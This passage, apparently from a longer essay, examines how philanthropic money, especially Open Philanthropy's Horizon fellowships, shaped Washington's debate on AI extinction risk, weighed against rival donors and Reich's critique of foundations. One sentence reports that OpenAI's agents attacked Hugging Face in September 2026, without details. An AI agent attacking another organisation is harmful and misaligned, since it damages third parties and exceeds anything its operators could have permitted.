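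Cremer wanted effective altruism to break up its large funding bodies, make its funding decisions more transparent, give ordinary members some control over the money and protect whistleblowers. She later complained that its leaders had adopted no important reforms, although they had held an essay contest for critics and left 253 comments on her paper.

### The Horizon fellowships

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, made the Horizon Institute for Public Service the main example of donors staffing government. Horizon is a non-profit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology for policy work, then pays them while they work for a government office or think tank. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training,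 interview with possible hosts, and spend one or two years with one that accepts them. Most received $105,000 a year, while recent graduates received $70,000. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies.

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of Horizon fellows. A year later, Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and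 Senate Commerce committees.

Horizon was a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending in Washington. Open Philanthropy had also made two grants totalling $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In the spring of 2023 it gave $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, an older and much larger think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed members of the Omidyar Network a detailed proposal for licensing AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. In September, Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". RAND confirmed the email but said the proposal was unfinished and that no funder influences RAND's conclusions.

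The critics Politico quoted had different complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy, and that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the Biden White House's principles for AI, thought the network had hidden its conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, objected to fellows working on subjects in which their funders have an interest. David Skaggs, a former chairman of the House office that investigates ethics complaints, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

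Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not choose where fellows went. He also pointed to older programmes that pay for congressional fellows, such as TechCongress. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had not helped to select or place fellows. He also said licensing would burden rich companies like OpenAI while sparing smaller ones that built less dangerous systems.

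In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that a fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that they need not hold any particular worldview. The document therefore doesn't prove that anyone had to pass a test of belief. Even without screening, though, a fellowship that advertises this interest will probably attract people who share it.

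The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* followed Horizon's fellowship programme into 2025. By then, Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation, and many had gone on to permanent jobs. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds, also gave millions of dollars, but the public can't tell whose money that was.

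The newspaper looked most closely at limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. One fellow had worked in favour of such limits at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow in his office, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His staff did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. National security hawks want the same controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, so Banks had plenty of reason to introduce the bill without a fellow's influence. Some fellows have also published essays against heavy regulation and predictions of an AI apocalypse.

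Comparing offices with and without fellows, before and after the fellows arrived, would give better evidence of their influence than any of these examples. Suppose that offices with a fellow introduce four bills a year on extreme AI risks, and similar offices without a fellow introduce one. The fellows seem to account for three bills. But if their offices were already introducing three a year before they arrived, and the other offices have stayed at one, the fellows account for one bill at most. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The known effect on law is modest, since Blumenthal's licensing plan did not pass and Congress left Banks's bill out of the final defence act for 2026.

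Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than 20 times the budget for Horizon's first group of fellows (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The sums aren't quite comparable, because a fellow works inside an office and can advise on a bill before any lobbyist sees it.

Horizon's supporters and critics agree that offices accept the fellows because Congress employs too few people who understand the technology. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships were not a long-term answer and that government needed its own permanent experts. AI companies have also begun to pay for placements. According to TNW, Anthropic has committed $150 million to put 1,000 fellows in non-profits.

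### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument depends on the assumption that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. The philosopher Huw Price, who had founded Cambridge's centre on existential risk with Tallinn and Martin Rees, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both.

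Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the assumption that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. They published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. If the assumption were correct, those who read the catastrophe headlines should have become less worried about present harms.

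The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms. In every group, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

The experiments are good evidence about individual opinions just after people read a few headlines. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and no evidence about legislators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction has no hearing left for biased hiring software. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that people in the field felt they would "get one shot" before Congress lost interest. A RAND spokesman answered that analysts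 can and should discuss both. Congress has since held many hearings on AI, so the fear of having a single chance looks exaggerated, but staff time is still limited.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps that critics often skip. For example, a critic who says that such talk brings AI companies more investment has to show that investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the investment drew attention away from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and would also have made more people afraid of AI.

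Donors spent little on reaching ordinary people until recently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that for a decade they put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions, and then began to pay for videos by popular creators. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One of its paid collaborations got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Money can clearly buy an audience, but view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

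Public alarm rose most sharply in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of catastrophe. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in a week as in the previous year. By then 64% thought AI could threaten humanity's survival and 80% expected widespread job losses, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

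Donors had funded people who were ready to explain the attack and the resignation, although they had paid for neither event. Nate Soares of MIRI had arranged to see one member of Congress that month, and about six turned up with urgent questions. By then MIRI had operated for a quarter of a century, largely on donations. The donors' most important effect on public debate was probably to sustain an argument and its advocates through years when few people listened, so that both were available when something frightening happened.

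### Two opposite complaints

Some critics think the money helps AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products do now. They include Raji and Venkatasubramanian, as well as AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Berlin. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives to tobacco executives. The group doubts that the AI executives secretly agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely saw how powerful the extinction story was and used it.

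The other camp thinks donors give the money to hold AI companies back. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and says the result is a top-down movement with no grassroots.

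Both camps can point to real grants, but they can't both be right about the overall effect. Some of the companies' behaviour supports the first camp. In 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress to introduce licensing for AI, and the heads of the main laboratories signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But in 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put money into Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. If fear of extinction were simply good for business, Brockman would have little reason to fund opposition to the laws it inspires. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* adds that AI companies discourage their staff from talking publicly about extinction, which they would be unlikely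 to do if they were using it as marketing.

Sacks's evidence is weaker still. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, as proof that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion. Ipsos had found almost the same gap in 2022, at 78% and 35%, before ChatGPT was released and before donors paid for much public advertising. American opinion of AI had since improved slightly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study gave much the same answer.

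Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter makes it harder to believe that donors manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, carries her summary of a study that found the public neither worried nor mobilised by warnings of AI doomsday, and she wrote there that years of "human extinction" messages had failed to move people. If she is right, the donors' spending on those messages failed and can't have created the distrust. Her case about the news media is stronger. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that a documentary put Yudkowsky beside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as if their expertise were equal. Donor support makes it easier for advocates to be available for interviews, whatever their credentials. However, the film sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States, by one estimate.

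### What the $2.9 billion counts

Weiss-Blatt's totals have grown quickly. In her early summaries, she gave figures of $500 million and $883 million. She later said in a post on X, preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, that these had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million and that the true figures were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In her map of October 2026, she put the total at $2.9 billion, including money she projects as well as money already spent. Only the money already spent bears on Sacks's charge, because projected money can't have caused any fear that people already feel.

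Even a figure for past gifts can mislead. The $665 million was only the paper value of Buterin's tokens, and most of what remained after losses seems to have gone into an endowment. Excluding that transfer, the institute spent about $100 million from 2021 to 2025, not all of it on AI. Replacing $665 million with $100 million lowers Weiss-Blatt's higher early total from about $1.5 billion to just under $1 billion.

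That is still a lot of money for a cause few people had heard of in 2014. The correction matters more for judging it against other spending, because critics often compare everything these donors have ever promised with one year of someone else's budget.

### Donors who pay for work on present harms

Donors worried about extinction compete with other donors, some of them equally rich. In January 2017 LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, gave $10 million each to a new Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. TechRadar's *Tech giants are funding a defensive war chest* reported a total of $27 million, with the Knight Foundation among the other donors. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the fund, which was meant to give philosophers, religious leaders and others outside computing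 a say in how AI develops. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million that year, so the two sides were giving similar amounts at the time.

The gap widened as Open Philanthropy's giving grew. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, tried to narrow it. Their coalition, Humanity AI, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, labour, culture and security. That is about $100 million a year, roughly two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. Humanity AI covers a broader range of subjects, so it would spend much less on any one present harm.

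AI executives also pay for some research on present problems. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that Altman gave $14 million to a $60 million study of cash payments. The study followed 3,000 lower-income people in Texas and Illinois for three years, paying about a third of them $1,000 a month and the rest $50. The larger payments gave people more freedom in choosing work and housing but did not solve problems such as chronic illness. Altman has since become less confident that fixed payments are the answer to AI's effect on jobs.

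Raji told Politico that money was only part of her side's disadvantage. Groups concerned with civil rights, labour and consumers have different priorities, while effective altruists largely agree with one another and so coordinate easily. Although the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others held a briefing in Congress on AI's present harms in September 2023, she still considered them badly outmatched. Humanity AI's $500 million will not by itself align the priorities of its ten foundations or the many groups they support.

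### Foundations in a democracy

Rival donors make the contest fairer, but voters don't choose any of them. In his 2018 book *Just Giving*, the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich (not the former labour secretary Robert B. Reich) argues that a large foundation exercises private power over public matters. A business that ignores its customers loses sales, and a politician who ignores voters can lose office, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. It may disclose little, it can last for ever under its donor's instructions, and taxpayers subsidise it.

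Americans once took this objection seriously. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation, his advisers tried to calm critics by offering to cap its endowment at $100 million, roughly $3 billion today, and to limit its lifespan. They also offered to let a group including the president, the chief justice and several university presidents reject new trustees. The Senate still refused, and Rockefeller got his charter from New York State in 1913 without those limits.

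Reich nevertheless defends foundations on two grounds. The first is that they can support things a majority does not want, so government is not the only judge of the public good. He thinks this argument has some force but is limited, because the preferences foundations add are mostly those of the rich. His stronger argument is that a foundation can pay for a risky experiment for 20 years, while companies need profits soon and politicians need results before the next election. If the experiment works, voters can decide through their government whether to adopt it.

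The early gifts for AI risk research fit Reich's defence well. Almost nobody else was funding the subject, results were uncertain, and governments later set up their own institutes. SETI fits partly, because donors have waited decades for a result, but government has hardly taken it up again. B612 comes close to fitting, because NASA later chose to build a telescope, although B612's donors never paid for one.

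Paying the salaries of people who help write laws and advertising in favour of AI regulation are harder to defend as discovery, because they affect the decision that Reich wants to leave to voters and their representatives. His argument for pluralism can still cover such spending, particularly where companies lobby on the other side, but only if several donors with different views take part. For much of the time that Open Philanthropy was building its network in Washington, no other donor worried about AI risk gave on a similar scale.

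The new company charities raise the same problem with far more money. At the listing price, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is worth more than 20 times Rockefeller's proposed limit, adjusted for inflation, and the company needed only its shareholders' approval to create it.
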